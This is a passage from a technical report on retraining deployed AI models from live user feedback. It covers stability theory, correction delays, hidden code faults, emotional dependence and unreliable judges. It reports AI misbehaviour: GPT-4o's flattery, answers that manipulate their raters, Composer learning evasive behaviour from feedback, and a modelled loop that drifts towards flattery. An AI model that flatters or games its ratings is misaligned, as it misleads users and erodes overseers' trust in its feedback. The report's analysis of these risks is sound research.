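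Krueger and colleagues see danger in training that takes a model's influence on future data into account, whereas Gauthier and colleagues see danger in ignoring that influence. The disagreement depends largely on whether the raters are reliable. Gauthier and colleagues' remedy assumes that new ratings reveal an answer's true quality. An overrated answer would then lose points at the next retraining, so training that looks ahead would discourage it. But if an answer can win over its raters, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations, the same term in the formula would encourage more answers like it and so reward manipulation.

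### AI agents as users and raters

Software can now supply feedback. Weeks and colleagues used hostile agents that needed no human supervision. For one of their three methods, they made an existing language model abusive with a few written examples instead of training a toxic chatbot. Automation weakens the argument from dilution, which assumes that hostile users are few and have limited time.

Those agents wrote messages but didn't rate answers. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, an AI model did rate answers, as a substitute for human judgement. It was a fixed copy of Llama-3.2-1B, from the same family as the model being trained. The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' study also generated the ratings that trained the model. None of these experiments examined AI agents that use a commercial product on people's behalf and rate it as they go.

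If such agents became common, the number of ratings would be a poor guide to the number of independent opinions. When a thousand people judge an answer, some of their mistakes cancel out, but a thousand copies of one AI model would tend to make the same mistake, and training would treat it as a strong consensus. If the raters were also copies of the model in training, they would share its blind spots, so its errors could persist even if nobody attacked the feedback channel.

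## Whether repeated retraining settles down or runs away

If live feedback works as Cursor hopes, later versions of a model should need smaller and smaller corrections, until retraining hardly changes it. If approval is the wrong target, or hostile users steer the updates, retraining could keep moving the model in a bad direction, perhaps by larger steps each time. Researchers have worked out the conditions for each outcome, though mostly for models far simpler than a chatbot.

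### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could reliably forecast the economy, because a published forecast changes what people do. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied by showing that at least one forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*).

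*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020, revised 2021) brought this idea into machine learning. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that thinks a customer may default charges her more interest, which makes default more likely. When the bank later retrains its model on her record, the new model learns partly from the effects of the old one.

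Traffic forecasts, by contrast, tend to make themselves less accurate, because drivers avoid routes with predicted delays. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, use the example of a route that takes longer in the rain. Suppose rain would add 20 minutes if nobody saw a forecast, and each predicted minute of delay keeps enough drivers away to shorten the actual delay by a quarter of a minute. The first model predicts 20 minutes, and the actual delay is 15. The retrained model predicts 15, and the delay is 16.25. The next versions predict 16.25, 15.94 and 16.02. At 16 minutes the forecast and the delay agree, so retraining leaves the model unchanged.

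That model is a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues define one as a set of weights θ* that satisfies

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta^{*})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here 𝓓(θ*) is the data people generate while the model with weights θ* is in use, z is one example from it, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of error. The formula means that no other weights would have a lower average loss on the data that results from using this model.

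In a chatbot, the closest counterpart to these forecasting models is the reward model, whose scores help determine which answers users rate next.

### A condition under which the loop must settle

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

The sensitivity ε measures how much the data change when the model changes. To compare two sets of data, the researchers use the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if each were a pile of soil. A low ε means people behave much the same whichever version of the model they use.

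The smoothness β measures how strongly a change in the data alters the push on the weights during training. The curvature γ measures how steeply the loss rises around the best weights. When γ is large, a given change in that push moves the best weights only slightly, but when the loss is nearly flat, the same change can move them a long way.

To see why the condition works, take two models whose weights are one unit apart. The data they generate differ by at most ε, so at any given weights, the slopes of the average loss on the two datasets differ by at most εβ. Retraining moves each model to the weights that minimize the average loss on its own dataset. At the first model's new weights, the slope on the first dataset is zero, so the slope on the second is at most εβ. The slope on the second dataset rises by at least γ for each unit of distance from the second model's new weights, so the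 retrained models are at most εβ/γ units apart. If that ratio is below 1, they are closer together than the original models were.

A stable point is its own successor, so every other model moves towards it. After *k* rounds,

$$\|\theta_k - \theta^{*}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k} \|\theta_0 - \theta^{*}\|$$

With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than 0.1% of its starting value. With a ratio of 0.9, this takes 66 rounds. If reactions arrive before each update, that is about two weeks on a five-hour cycle and five and a half years on a monthly one. A shorter cycle therefore brings either outcome sooner, whether the loop settles or runs away.

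Perdomo and colleagues show that removing any one of the assumptions can prevent convergence. Suppose a navigation app forecasts the chance of a jam on a road. If it forecasts 50% or more, drivers avoid the road, which stays clear. If it forecasts less, they take the road and jam it. An app retrained on the latest day's traffic will alternate forever between forecasting a 100% chance of a jam and a 0% chance. No stable point exists, because a tiny change in the forecast around 50% causes a large change in the data.

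Curvature matters even when the model has very little influence. If the loss is a sloping straight line, the best weight is always at one end of the permitted range. A slight change in the data can reverse the slope and move the best weight to the opposite end.

How often a company should release new versions also depends on how strongly the model affects the data. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared releasing a new version after every training example with releasing one only after many examples. Both methods settle when the ratio is below 1. In their simulations, frequent releases generally did better when the effect was weak, and infrequent releases did better when it was strong. Each release changes the data that the next update learns from, so when that change is large, it helps to learn more from one version's data before releasing another.

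This is probably a stronger reason to update frequently for code suggestions than for companionship or advice. A programmer can often judge a suggestion by whether it does what she was already about to do, but someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may gradually come to want the kind of answer it gives.

### When the model's influence dominates

Many real systems may not meet the 2020 condition. On a video site, the order of the videos can affect what people watch more than the videos themselves do. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks whether retraining can still settle in such a case.

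In Hardt's main example, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video. They watch a video for longer if it is good, but also if the platform displays it prominently, which it does when the predicted time is high. Hardt therefore writes the average watch time as *a* times a stable signal *s* plus *b* times the current prediction *f*. The stable signal, which here might be the quality of the video, doesn't depend on the model.

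Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty δ times the square of the prediction, which discourages large predictions. If the average watch time is *y*, the prediction that minimises this sum is *y*/(1 + δ). Each round of retraining therefore gives

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{a\,s + b\,f_t}{1+\delta}$$

The letters *a* and *b* replace Hardt's α and β, because β already stands for smoothness. Setting the new prediction equal to the old one gives the point at which retraining changes nothing:

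$$f^{*} = \frac{a}{1+\delta-b}\;s$$

Each round multiplies the distance from this point by *b*/(1 + δ), so the loop settles if *b* is positive and less than 1 + δ.

If *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 1.2, the platform's own prediction counts six times as much as the stable signal. With no penalty, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 per round. With a penalty of 0.5, the factor is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, so the deviation shrinks and the prediction settles at 0.2/0.3, or two thirds, of the signal.

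Now suppose the stable signal is 3 minutes for video A and 1 minute for video B, but the first model wrongly predicts 0 minutes for A and 5 for B. The table shows the predicted minutes in later rounds.

| Round | A, no penalty | B, no penalty | A, penalty 0.5 | B, penalty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 13.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 15.6 | 36.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
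| 20 | 112 | 229 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

Without the penalty, retraining never corrects the first model's mistake. The platform keeps promoting B, people keep watching it, and B's lead over A grows every round. On a real platform, the length of the video, if nothing else, would eventually limit this growth. With the penalty, A overtakes B in the seventh round and stays ahead.

However, the penalised model ends up predicting 2 minutes for A, while visitors watch for 0.2 × 3 + 1.2 × 2 = 3 minutes. Hardt stresses that retraining recovers the direction of the stable signal and not its size. The model therefore gets the ranking and the proportions between videos right, but not the absolute numbers.

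A platform could also use the recursion to measure its own influence, *b*. With the penalty, each change in the predictions is 0.8 times the previous one, and multiplying 0.8 by 1.5 gives *b* = 1.2. Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure *b*, even if the loop is running away, provided that *a*, *b* and the signal stay the same during those rounds.

If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this works for any positive *b*, however large, as long as the first model isn't the exact opposite of the signal. For example, if clicks depend 90% on display ranking and 10% on quality, he predicts that the loop will still settle on quality. His bound for these proportions shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per round, so a model that starts out unrelated to quality, at an angle of 90 degrees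 to it, needs up to 30 rounds to come within five degrees.

### Limits of the stable signal

The ranking is preserved only if the model influences every item equally. Hardt also analyses what happens when *b* varies between items. Suppose two videos have a stable signal of 1 minute each, with *a* = 0.2 and a penalty of 0.5 as before. If *b* is 1.2 for one video and 0.6 for the other, their predictions settle at 0.67 and 0.22. One score is three times the other, although the videos are equally good, because viewers of the first are more easily swayed by where the platform puts it. In a chatbot, the equivalent would be a subject on which users rely heavily on what the model has already told them.

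Hardt's penalty pulls predictions towards zero, whereas the KL penalty used to train language models pulls a new version towards a reference version. The toy model's recursion can be adapted to that case, though the results that follow are not Hardt's. If the reference never changes, the deviation in the example is still multiplied by 0.8 each round, and the loop settles at two thirds of the signal plus five thirds of the reference version's predictions, which magnifies any errors in the reference. If the reference is always the latest version, the factor becomes (1.2 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or about 1.13, and the loop still runs away, though more slowly than before.

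Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text that earlier versions wrote. If a fixed 10% of each new training set is fresh, high-quality text and the latest version wrote the rest, the model's difference from the fresh text shrinks by 10% per round and falls to about 12% of its original size after 20 rounds. Progress is much slower if the developer also keeps all the old generated text. With 10% of each addition fresh, halving the difference eventually requires multiplying the total number of rounds by about a thousand. In both cases the fresh text is the stable signal, so the outcome is only as good as that text.

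### Stability from a mixture of versions

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, drop every assumption about how people respond to the model. The data may change abruptly, as in the navigation example, or depend on the whole history of earlier versions. In exchange, they require only a stable mixture, which is a set of models used at random in fixed proportions, instead of a single stable model.

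Their proof relies on a quantity called regret. After *T* releases, add up the losses that the versions incurred on the data they each generated. Then find the single model that would have had the lowest total loss on all those data. Regret is the difference between the two totals. Let θₜ be the weights of the *t*-th version, and let Lₜ(θ) be the average loss of a model with weights θ on the data that this version generates. Apart from sampling error, which averages out,

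$$\frac{L_1(\theta_1)+\cdots+L_T(\theta_T)}{T} \;\le\; \min_{\theta'}\frac{L_1(\theta')+\cdots+L_T(\theta')}{T} + \frac{\text{Regret}}{T}$$

The left side is the average loss of a mixture that uses all *T* versions equally often. The right side is the loss of the best single replacement, plus a remainder. For many standard training methods, regret grows more slowly than *T*, so the remainder shrinks towards zero and no single replacement would do noticeably better than the mixture.

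If the navigation app learns only from the latest day, its forecast swings between 1 and 0 and is wrong every time. A constant forecast of 1/2 would have a quarter of the squared error, so the app has high regret and its versions don't form a stable mixture. If the app instead retrains on all past days, its forecasts run 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, approaching 1/2. Averaging over history stabilizes the loop, but online learning for language models usually discards old data to stay on-policy. Farina and Perdomo's result also covers gradient descent on fresh data alone, but only if the steps shrink in the right way over successive releases.

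A company with a stable mixture would keep its old versions running and pick one at random for each request. No single model would have done better on the pooled data, so the company would have no reason to retrain. Farina and Perdomo use the example of schools in Wisconsin. Schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, so pupils' actual chances jump at that cutoff. A school department using a mixture would score each pupil with a randomly chosen model, and the pupil would respond to that model's score.

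In Cursor's cycle, by contrast, each new version of Composer replaces the last. A stable mixture of versions doesn't guarantee that the newest one is stable or good. The mixture may also include versions that a company would never want to keep. OpenAI, for example, could hardly have kept giving some users the flattering GPT-4o of April 2025 for the sake of stability.

Collecting enough versions can be slow because the number of releases this approach needs grows steeply with the accuracy required. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce this number to roughly *d* log(1/τ), where *d* is the number of adjustable weights and τ is the permitted error. Each release shows which way the loss slopes, and the procedure uses this to rule out a large part of the remaining range of models. It then calculates the proportions of the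 mixture without further releases. They prove that no method can manage with far fewer releases when τ is very small.

For a model with 20 weights and a permitted error of 0.001, the formula gives about 140 releases, ignoring constant factors. That might be practical for a credit score, but the number would be impractically large for a language model with billions of weights. The company doesn't need the mixture when Perdomo and colleagues' ratio is at most 1. It can instead average the weights of the models the procedure has found, and the resulting single model is stable to within the permitted error.

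### What a settled loop may have settled on

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call echo chambers "an apt metaphor for stable points", because the data that a stable model generates give no reason to change it. Another model might do better, but the company can't learn this from the data it has, since people would behave differently under that model.

In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a platform predicts clicks on two kinds of item. Without the platform's influence, 60% of visitors would click on the first kind and 40% on the second. For each percentage point that a prediction is above or below 50%, the actual click rate moves a quarter of a point in the same direction. Repeated retraining moves the prediction for the first kind from 60% to 62.5% and then to 63.1%, and it settles at 63.3%, where it matches the actual click rate. The prediction for the second kind settles at 36.7%.

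The platform could achieve a lower squared error by predicting 70% and 30%. Visitors would then click 65% and 35% of the time, so both predictions would be wrong. But the exaggeration makes visitors' behaviour more one-sided and so easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the wrong predictions add. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Krueger and colleagues' predictors came to steer in a similar way when an outer loop selected for it. Ordinary retraining doesn't optimise for such gains, which is an advantage because "optimal" in this literature means only that the loss is low.

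A stable point can also have a high loss. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable point is close to the model with the lowest possible loss when the ratio is below 1 and the loss meets some further conditions. Farina and Perdomo note that without such conditions, the stable point can have the highest loss of any model.

None of these researchers studied flattery, so the claim that a loop can settle on it is an inference from their theory. Hardt suggests that the stable signal might be quality, but in his equations it is the part of people's response that the model doesn't cause. If users consistently give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, whichever version of the model they use, that preference is part of the stable signal. The penalty that stops the loop from running away would then push the model towards agreeing with users. If ratings are only part of the reward, as hearts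 were at Meta, the loop should settle on a mix of the behaviours that the different parts reward.

Research on models that learn from their own selected outputs supports the same conclusion. Users of image generators often receive several versions of a picture and post the one they like. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that if people choose according to some reward, repeated retraining on their choices maximises that reward's average.

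Even a weak user preference can push a model to an extreme over repeated retraining. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are flattering. Users see two answers at a time and keep one, and when only one of the two is flattering, they keep the flattering one 60% of the time. Each new version reproduces the mix of answers that users kept. If the share of flattering answers is *p*, the next share is *p* + 0.2*p*(1 − *p*). It rises to 11.8% after one round, passes half in the twelfth and reaches 90% in the twenty-second. The changes then shrink as the share approaches 100%, so an engineer who looked only at how much each version differed from the last would correctly conclude that the loop was settling down, even though almost all of the model's answers had become flattering.

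Dishonest choices can prevent even this kind of convergence. According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), the model still improves by users' standards each round if the scores behind the manipulated choices are positively correlated with what users want. If the correlation is negative, the average reward may oscillate without reaching its maximum.

### How far the theory is from language models

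These results assume much simpler systems than a commercial chatbot. The 2020 theorem requires a loss shaped like a single bowl, and the loss of a large neural network, as a function of its weights, does not have that shape. The guarantee for mixtures also requires a convex loss, meaning one without separate valleys. In their second paper, Farina and Perdomo construct a simple non-convex loss for which no mixture is even approximately stable. The loss is lowest far from the data, but the data always appear exactly where the model is. Whatever mixture a developer chose, some other model would look better by at least a quarter of the loss's full range.

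Hardt's recursion avoids the problem by describing predictions instead of weights, and by assuming that each round of training finds the best possible prediction for every item. But an hourly update to a language model makes a small, noisy adjustment to weights that affect all its answers at once. These researchers also don't estimate the ratio, or Hardt's *a* and *b*, for a commercial chatbot, so their work doesn't show whether repeated retraining of a product such as Composer settles down.

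Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, come closer to current practice. One of their experiments concerns a router for language models, whose choices determine which responses the system samples and so what the router learns from next. They found that estimation errors carry over from one release to the next, because a version trained on an unlucky sample also changes the data its successors learn from. Standard confidence regions leave out this inherited error, so they can miss the stable point much more often than their stated confidence level implies, even after many rounds of retraining.

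## Whether more frequent updates shorten the correction lag

Two delays limit how soon a company can correct its model. The company chooses the update interval, which is the time between one version and the next. The evidence delay, which is the time between a harmful answer and the first sign of harm that the company can use, depends mostly on the kind of harm. A programmer rejects a bad code suggestion within seconds. But if the model wrongly tells a customer that she is too late to return a kettle, she may not find out until weeks later, when a friend gets a refund.

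The table adds the evidence delay to the average wait for the next update, which is half the time between updates. It leaves out the time for training and checks.

| Evidence delay | Monthly updates | Weekly updates | Five-hour updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 days | 3.5 days | 3.5 hours |
| 2 days | 17 days | 5.5 days | 2.1 days |
| 6 weeks | 57 days | 45.5 days | 42.1 days |
| 1 year | 380 days | 368.5 days | 365.1 days |

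Updating every five hours instead of every month cuts the correction lag by 99% if the evidence takes an hour to arrive, by about 25% if it takes six weeks, and by 4% if it takes a year.

### What removed the fault in four products

Tay, GPT-4o, Cursor Tab and Composer had very different update intervals, and their faults came to light in different ways.

| Product and fault | Update interval | How the company noticed | How long the fault lasted | What removed it |
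|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay: abusive tweets | Unknown | The tweets were public | Less than 16 hours | Microsoft switched Tay off |
| GPT-4o: flattery | About ten weeks | Users complained, and staff reviewed usage and feedback | About five days | A new system prompt, then a rollback |
| Cursor Tab: unwanted suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours | Users rejected them | Not published | Training on acceptances and rejections |
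| Composer: broken tool calls | About five hours | Not published | Not published | A changed reward |
| Composer: evasive questions | About five hours | Staff watched how often it edited code | Not published | A changed reward |

Tab was the only case in which learning from user feedback corrected the fault. Each rejection was evidence of the fault and also helped train the model to reduce it, although engineers first had to decide how many rejections were too many. Composer had learned its two faults from user feedback, so further updates with the same reward would have made them worse. After employees rewrote the reward, the short update cycle helped them release the fix quickly.

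The other two repairs didn't use the channel. According to BBC's *Tay*, Microsoft deactivated the chatbot so that its team could make "adjustments", so people would do the correcting while the bot was offline. GPT-4o's ten-week interval didn't affect its five-day lag, because neither repair needed a training run. The rollback took about a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. More frequent training wouldn't have shortened the roughly three days OpenAI took to notice the fault.

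OpenAI expects live use to reveal subtle problems that its tests miss, such as changes in tone. This is a good reason to read users' reactions quickly, but a company can do that without quickly retraining on them.

The comparison lacks its most useful figures, which are Cursor's, and the products differ in much more than their update intervals.

### Correcting a fault with old evidence

Online learning makes many corrections in a row, and when evidence arrives slowly, each correction responds to a version of the model that users no longer have. People make the same mistake with a shower that takes half a minute to warm up. They keep turning up the heat because the water is still cold, and it ends up too hot.

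A simple model shows how this limits the speed of correction:

$$e_{n+1} = e_n - k\,e_{n-d}$$

Here eₙ is the error of the n-th version, for example how far a chatbot leans towards flattery, with negative values for needless harshness. The evidence is d versions old, and k is the fraction of the observed error that each update is meant to remove.

Suppose the error has been 100 for some time and the evidence is always one version old, so d = 1. The table shows the error after each update for four values of k.

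| Update | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 75 | 50 | 0 | −20 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | −100 | −140 |
| 3 | 31 | −25 | −100 | −116 |
| 4 | 19 | −25 | 0 | 52 |
| 5 | 11 | −12.5 | 100 | 191 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 100 | 129 |

With k = 1, the first update removes the whole error. But the evidence for the second update is still about the old version, so the company subtracts another 100 and makes the chatbot as harsh as it used to be flattering. The chatbot then swings between flattering and harsh forever. The swings grow with k = 1.2 and die away with the smaller values.

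Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*, and later S. A. Kuruklis found the exact condition for the error to die away:

$$0 < k < 2\cos\frac{d\pi}{2d+1}$$

*The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$* (Matsunaga, 1999) extends the result to pairs of quantities that can influence each other. The limit can be derived by considering solutions in which each error is λ times the one before. Substituting such a solution into the model gives λᵈ(λ − 1) = −k. The error dies away if every λ that satisfies this equation, including the complex ones, has a magnitude below 1. As k rises from zero, it reaches the limit when a pair of solutions first reaches magnitude 1. This pair turns the error through an angle of π/(2d + 1) per update. For d = 1 the angle is 60 degrees, so a full cycle takes six updates, as in the column for k = 1.

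Suppose evidence of harm takes 48 hours to arrive. If the company updates every 48 hours, the evidence it has at each update is about the previous version, so d = 1. If it updates every 4.8 hours, the evidence is ten versions old.

| Time between updates | d | Limit on k per update | Limit per 48 hours | Error left after each 48 hours, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
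| 24 hours | 2 | 0.62 | 1.24 | 44% |
| 4.8 hours | 10 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 39% |
| Continuous | | | π/2, or 1.57 | 37% |

Updating ten times as often therefore raises the safe correction speed by only about half. A company correcting at that limit would never settle, so the last column uses a stricter measure, the share of the error left after each 48 hours with the best choice of k. With that k, each update eventually multiplies the error by d/(d + 1). Even continuous updating leaves 37% of the error after each 48 hours, compared with 50% for an update every 48 hours.

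A company that shortens its update cycle without reducing k can do worse than before. A k of 0.25 is best for 48-hour updates, but it is well above the limit of 0.15 for a 4.8-hour cycle, so the error keeps growing. A similar constraint applies when many machines train one neural network together, because some of them calculate their corrections from older weights. *At Stability's Edge* (2019) finds that the size of each training step must be inversely proportional to this delay for the same solutions to remain stable.

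A company could also keep each version for four days, so that it has evidence about the current version before every update. With k = 1, it could then remove the whole error at once. *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018) considers training on delayed information without random noise, and its guarantee for continual updating is no better than for taking a single step and waiting for the result. Both papers study delays inside a training run, which are much shorter and more regular than delays in users' reactions.

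The model is only an illustration, because Cursor and OpenAI haven't published the data needed to estimate k or d. It also assumes that the company doesn't account for the updates it has already made. Engineers who knew how much the last ten updates had reduced the error could subtract that from the old evidence and avoid correcting the same fault twice. But they would have to predict each update's effect before any users reacted to it, and the faults in GPT-4o and Composer arose because nobody had predicted what an update would do.

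### When reactions arrive within minutes

For a code suggestion, the evidence usually arrives long before the next update. In the model, d is then zero and a single update can remove the whole error, so a company that updates ten times as often corrects ten times as fast. Cursor's argument for speed is right in this case. Jackson and colleagues see room to make Tab's two-hour cycle much faster, which would shorten nearly all of the lag.

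Few products have enough users to update a model from feedback every two hours. Tab handles 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million every two hours. An online shop's assistant with 4,000 chats a day would have about 330 in the same time. If one customer in a hundred rated the answer, the update would rest on about three ratings, which could easily be misleading.

While Composer's tasks were short, its evidence also arrived within an hour. The usefulness of that evidence depends on whether the programmer's first reaction matches what they discover later.

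### How long faults in code stay hidden

Some faults in AI-written code surface long after the programmer has accepted it. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined about 302,600 changes that five AI coding assistants, including Cursor, made to public software projects. They ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each change to find the problems it introduced, then checked whether those problems remained in the latest version of the project.

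Of 464,900 tracked problems, 22.7% remained, including 21.3% of those less than three months old and 22.8% of those more than nine months old. These figures suggest that developers remove most problems early and leave the rest for a long time. If developers kept finding hidden problems at a steady rate, far fewer of the oldest ones should remain. However, the older and newer problems come from different changes and may not be comparable.

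About 89% of the problems the assistants introduced were poor style, such as unused variables, which may never harm anyone. A problem can also disappear because someone deleted the file without noticing the problem. Individual cases give a better idea of how long real bugs last. In Intel's librealsense project, GitHub Copilot used a constant it had never defined, and a maintainer added it more than three weeks later. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, an assistant called Devin used an undefined variable that would crash the program whenever that line ran. The bug was fixed 42 days later.

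If Composer had written the Firecrawl bug, the user might well have kept the edit and not objected within the hour, and training would have rewarded it. With an update every five hours, the company would have produced about 200 more versions before the bug was fixed. Frequent updates can't help with such a bug unless the company corrects the score it gave the edit weeks or months earlier. Jackson and colleagues don't mention doing this.

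A company could wait longer before counting an edit as a success, but how long code survives is also hard to interpret. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines of code for at least five months and tried 88 ways of comparing lines by AI agents with lines by people. Code from agents that worked under close human supervision, mostly Copilot, generally went unmodified for longer than human code. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the method. Across projects, 15 of 22 analyses showed developers modifying Devin's code sooner than human code when every line was treated as independent, but only three did after allowing for lines in the same project changing together.

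Code can also survive and still cause problems. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Xia and Miller in which developers replaced AI and human code at similar rates but made bug fixes to the AI code about 1.5 times as often. When Rahman and colleagues repeated that design on their own data, the bug-fix result depended on how they classified the purpose of each change. Cursor's finding that Composer's edits persisted 2.28% more often may also depend on definitions, such as whether an edit still counts as persisting after someone renames a variable in it.

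### How long emotional dependence takes to show

Early ratings can give the wrong impression of a chatbot's effect on its users. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a Llama model to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

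After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The warm versions were no more helpful at any stage. People became sadder each week about their conversations ending, and the sadness grew faster with the warm versions. Much of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access.

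Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences overestimate how much people will like such behaviour later. If the lead shrank steadily, it was still between 9 and 10 points after a week, the length of Meta's A/B tests of its AI characters. A company that updated its model every five hours could have trained on those early preferences more than a hundred times during the four weeks.

Dependence can take longer still to detect. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up with 114 adults a year after they took part in a five-week experiment. Some had used a chatbot daily for emotional support and social conversation, while the others had used AI as they normally would. On a scale from 5 to 20, the participants' average dependence on AI was 6.01 at the start, 6.33 after five weeks and 6.87 a year later. The increase over the first five weeks was too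 small to distinguish from chance, but the increase over the whole period was large enough to do so.

More than a third of that increase came in the first five weeks, so the change may have begun early and gone undetected because the study was small. A company with millions of users could probably detect it sooner if it asked them about dependence instead of counting thumbs-ups. The study doesn't show that the chatbots caused the increase. A year later, the people who had used one for emotional support were not measurably more dependent than the others, and AI products had changed considerably by then.

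Suh and colleagues did find a possible early warning. People who reported, just after the experiment, that they used AI for company or to escape their problems scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of problematic use a year later. The scale covers behavior such as losing sleep over a chatbot or hiding its use. Asking users about their motives might therefore shorten the evidence delay by months, which more frequent training can't do. But the researchers measured problematic use only once, so some of these people may already have had the problem when they reported their motives.

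## Whether users can tell if the model did well

Feedback that arrives within seconds is of little use if the user is mistaken about what the model did. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied what happens when a model trains on such mistakes night after night. The models were two versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. In each simulated "life", the model attempted 30 tasks a day, and a judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. Overnight training then adjusted a small set of added weights to make the model more likely to repeat those attempts. Kongsilp ran 127 lives, most lasting 14 days and the longest a year.

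### Five judges in a simulated shop

Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1,000 products. The model reads a request, such as one for men's loafers in size 6.5 under $60, and has 15 steps to search, browse and buy. A score from 0 to 1 measures how well the purchase matches the request, and Kongsilp counts anything below 0.5 as a failure. The simulated shopper knows how the purchase turned out and reacts to it. Each morning the model took an exam of 50 tasks it never trained on.

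| Judge | How it chose the lessons | Average exam score after 14 days (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | It used WebShop's own score | 63 |
| Stated verdict | It knew which kind of reaction the shopper meant to give | 42 |
| Interpreter | A separate, unchanging model read the request and the reaction, but never saw the result | 40 |
| Self | The model reviewed its own attempt | 27 |
| Self with feedback | The model reviewed its own attempt after hearing the shopper | 23 |
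| None | The model never trained | 14 |

The true outcome is an upper limit, since few companies know how every conversation turned out. The interpreter's score comes from a separate run with the same kind of shopper.

Models that judged themselves improved quickly, averaging 55 after a week, or 45 if they also heard the shopper, but all had declined by day 14. Kongsilp let five models that heard the shopper continue for a year. They peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to their starting score of 15 by day 14, and finished the year at 5. A model that trained on the true outcome finished at 61. Kongsilp also tried four designs for the added weights, including some meant to protect earlier learning, and none prevented the decline.

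The model mainly learned to complete a purchase. Before training, it bought something on only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of training on the true outcome, it bought something on 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. A score near zero meant that the model had stopped buying.

### Polite thanks for a failure

In these first runs, the shopper used a fixed kind of sentence for each outcome. Kongsilp then used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to word the reactions of more realistic shoppers, who might complain, settle for a poor match or give up politely. When the model failed to buy any loafers, for example, one shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left.

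A new version of the interpreter gave that attempt full marks. In three of the five runs with this version, the model learned from one to three attempts where it had politely given up on the first night, scored 3 or less the next day and never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57.

Kongsilp next built a stricter interpreter, which first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. If it isn't, the model doesn't learn from it. On recorded reactions, the strict interpreter mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the lenient one. Four of the five lives that used the strict interpreter scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by models trained on the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up.

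The four survivors then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, no better than self-judging. At least 90% of their lessons were still successes, but they had only about two lessons a day, while models trained on the true outcome had about 20. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few lessons caused the decline, because models with even fewer had kept their gains for two weeks in an earlier run. Training on two true outcomes a day would help settle the question.

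Across 97 WebShop lives, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to score lower on day 14. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that ranking the lives by share of failures exactly reversed their ranking by score. This figure overstates the effect because it includes models that trained on the true outcome, which had no failed lessons and high scores. Without them, the correlation is −0.61. The relationship is also partly circular, since a model that has stopped buying can only produce failures.

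The first night is better evidence, because every model starts at about the same level. Of the 20 lives that relied on an interpreter, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that one never learned anything.

### When the customer can't see the outcome

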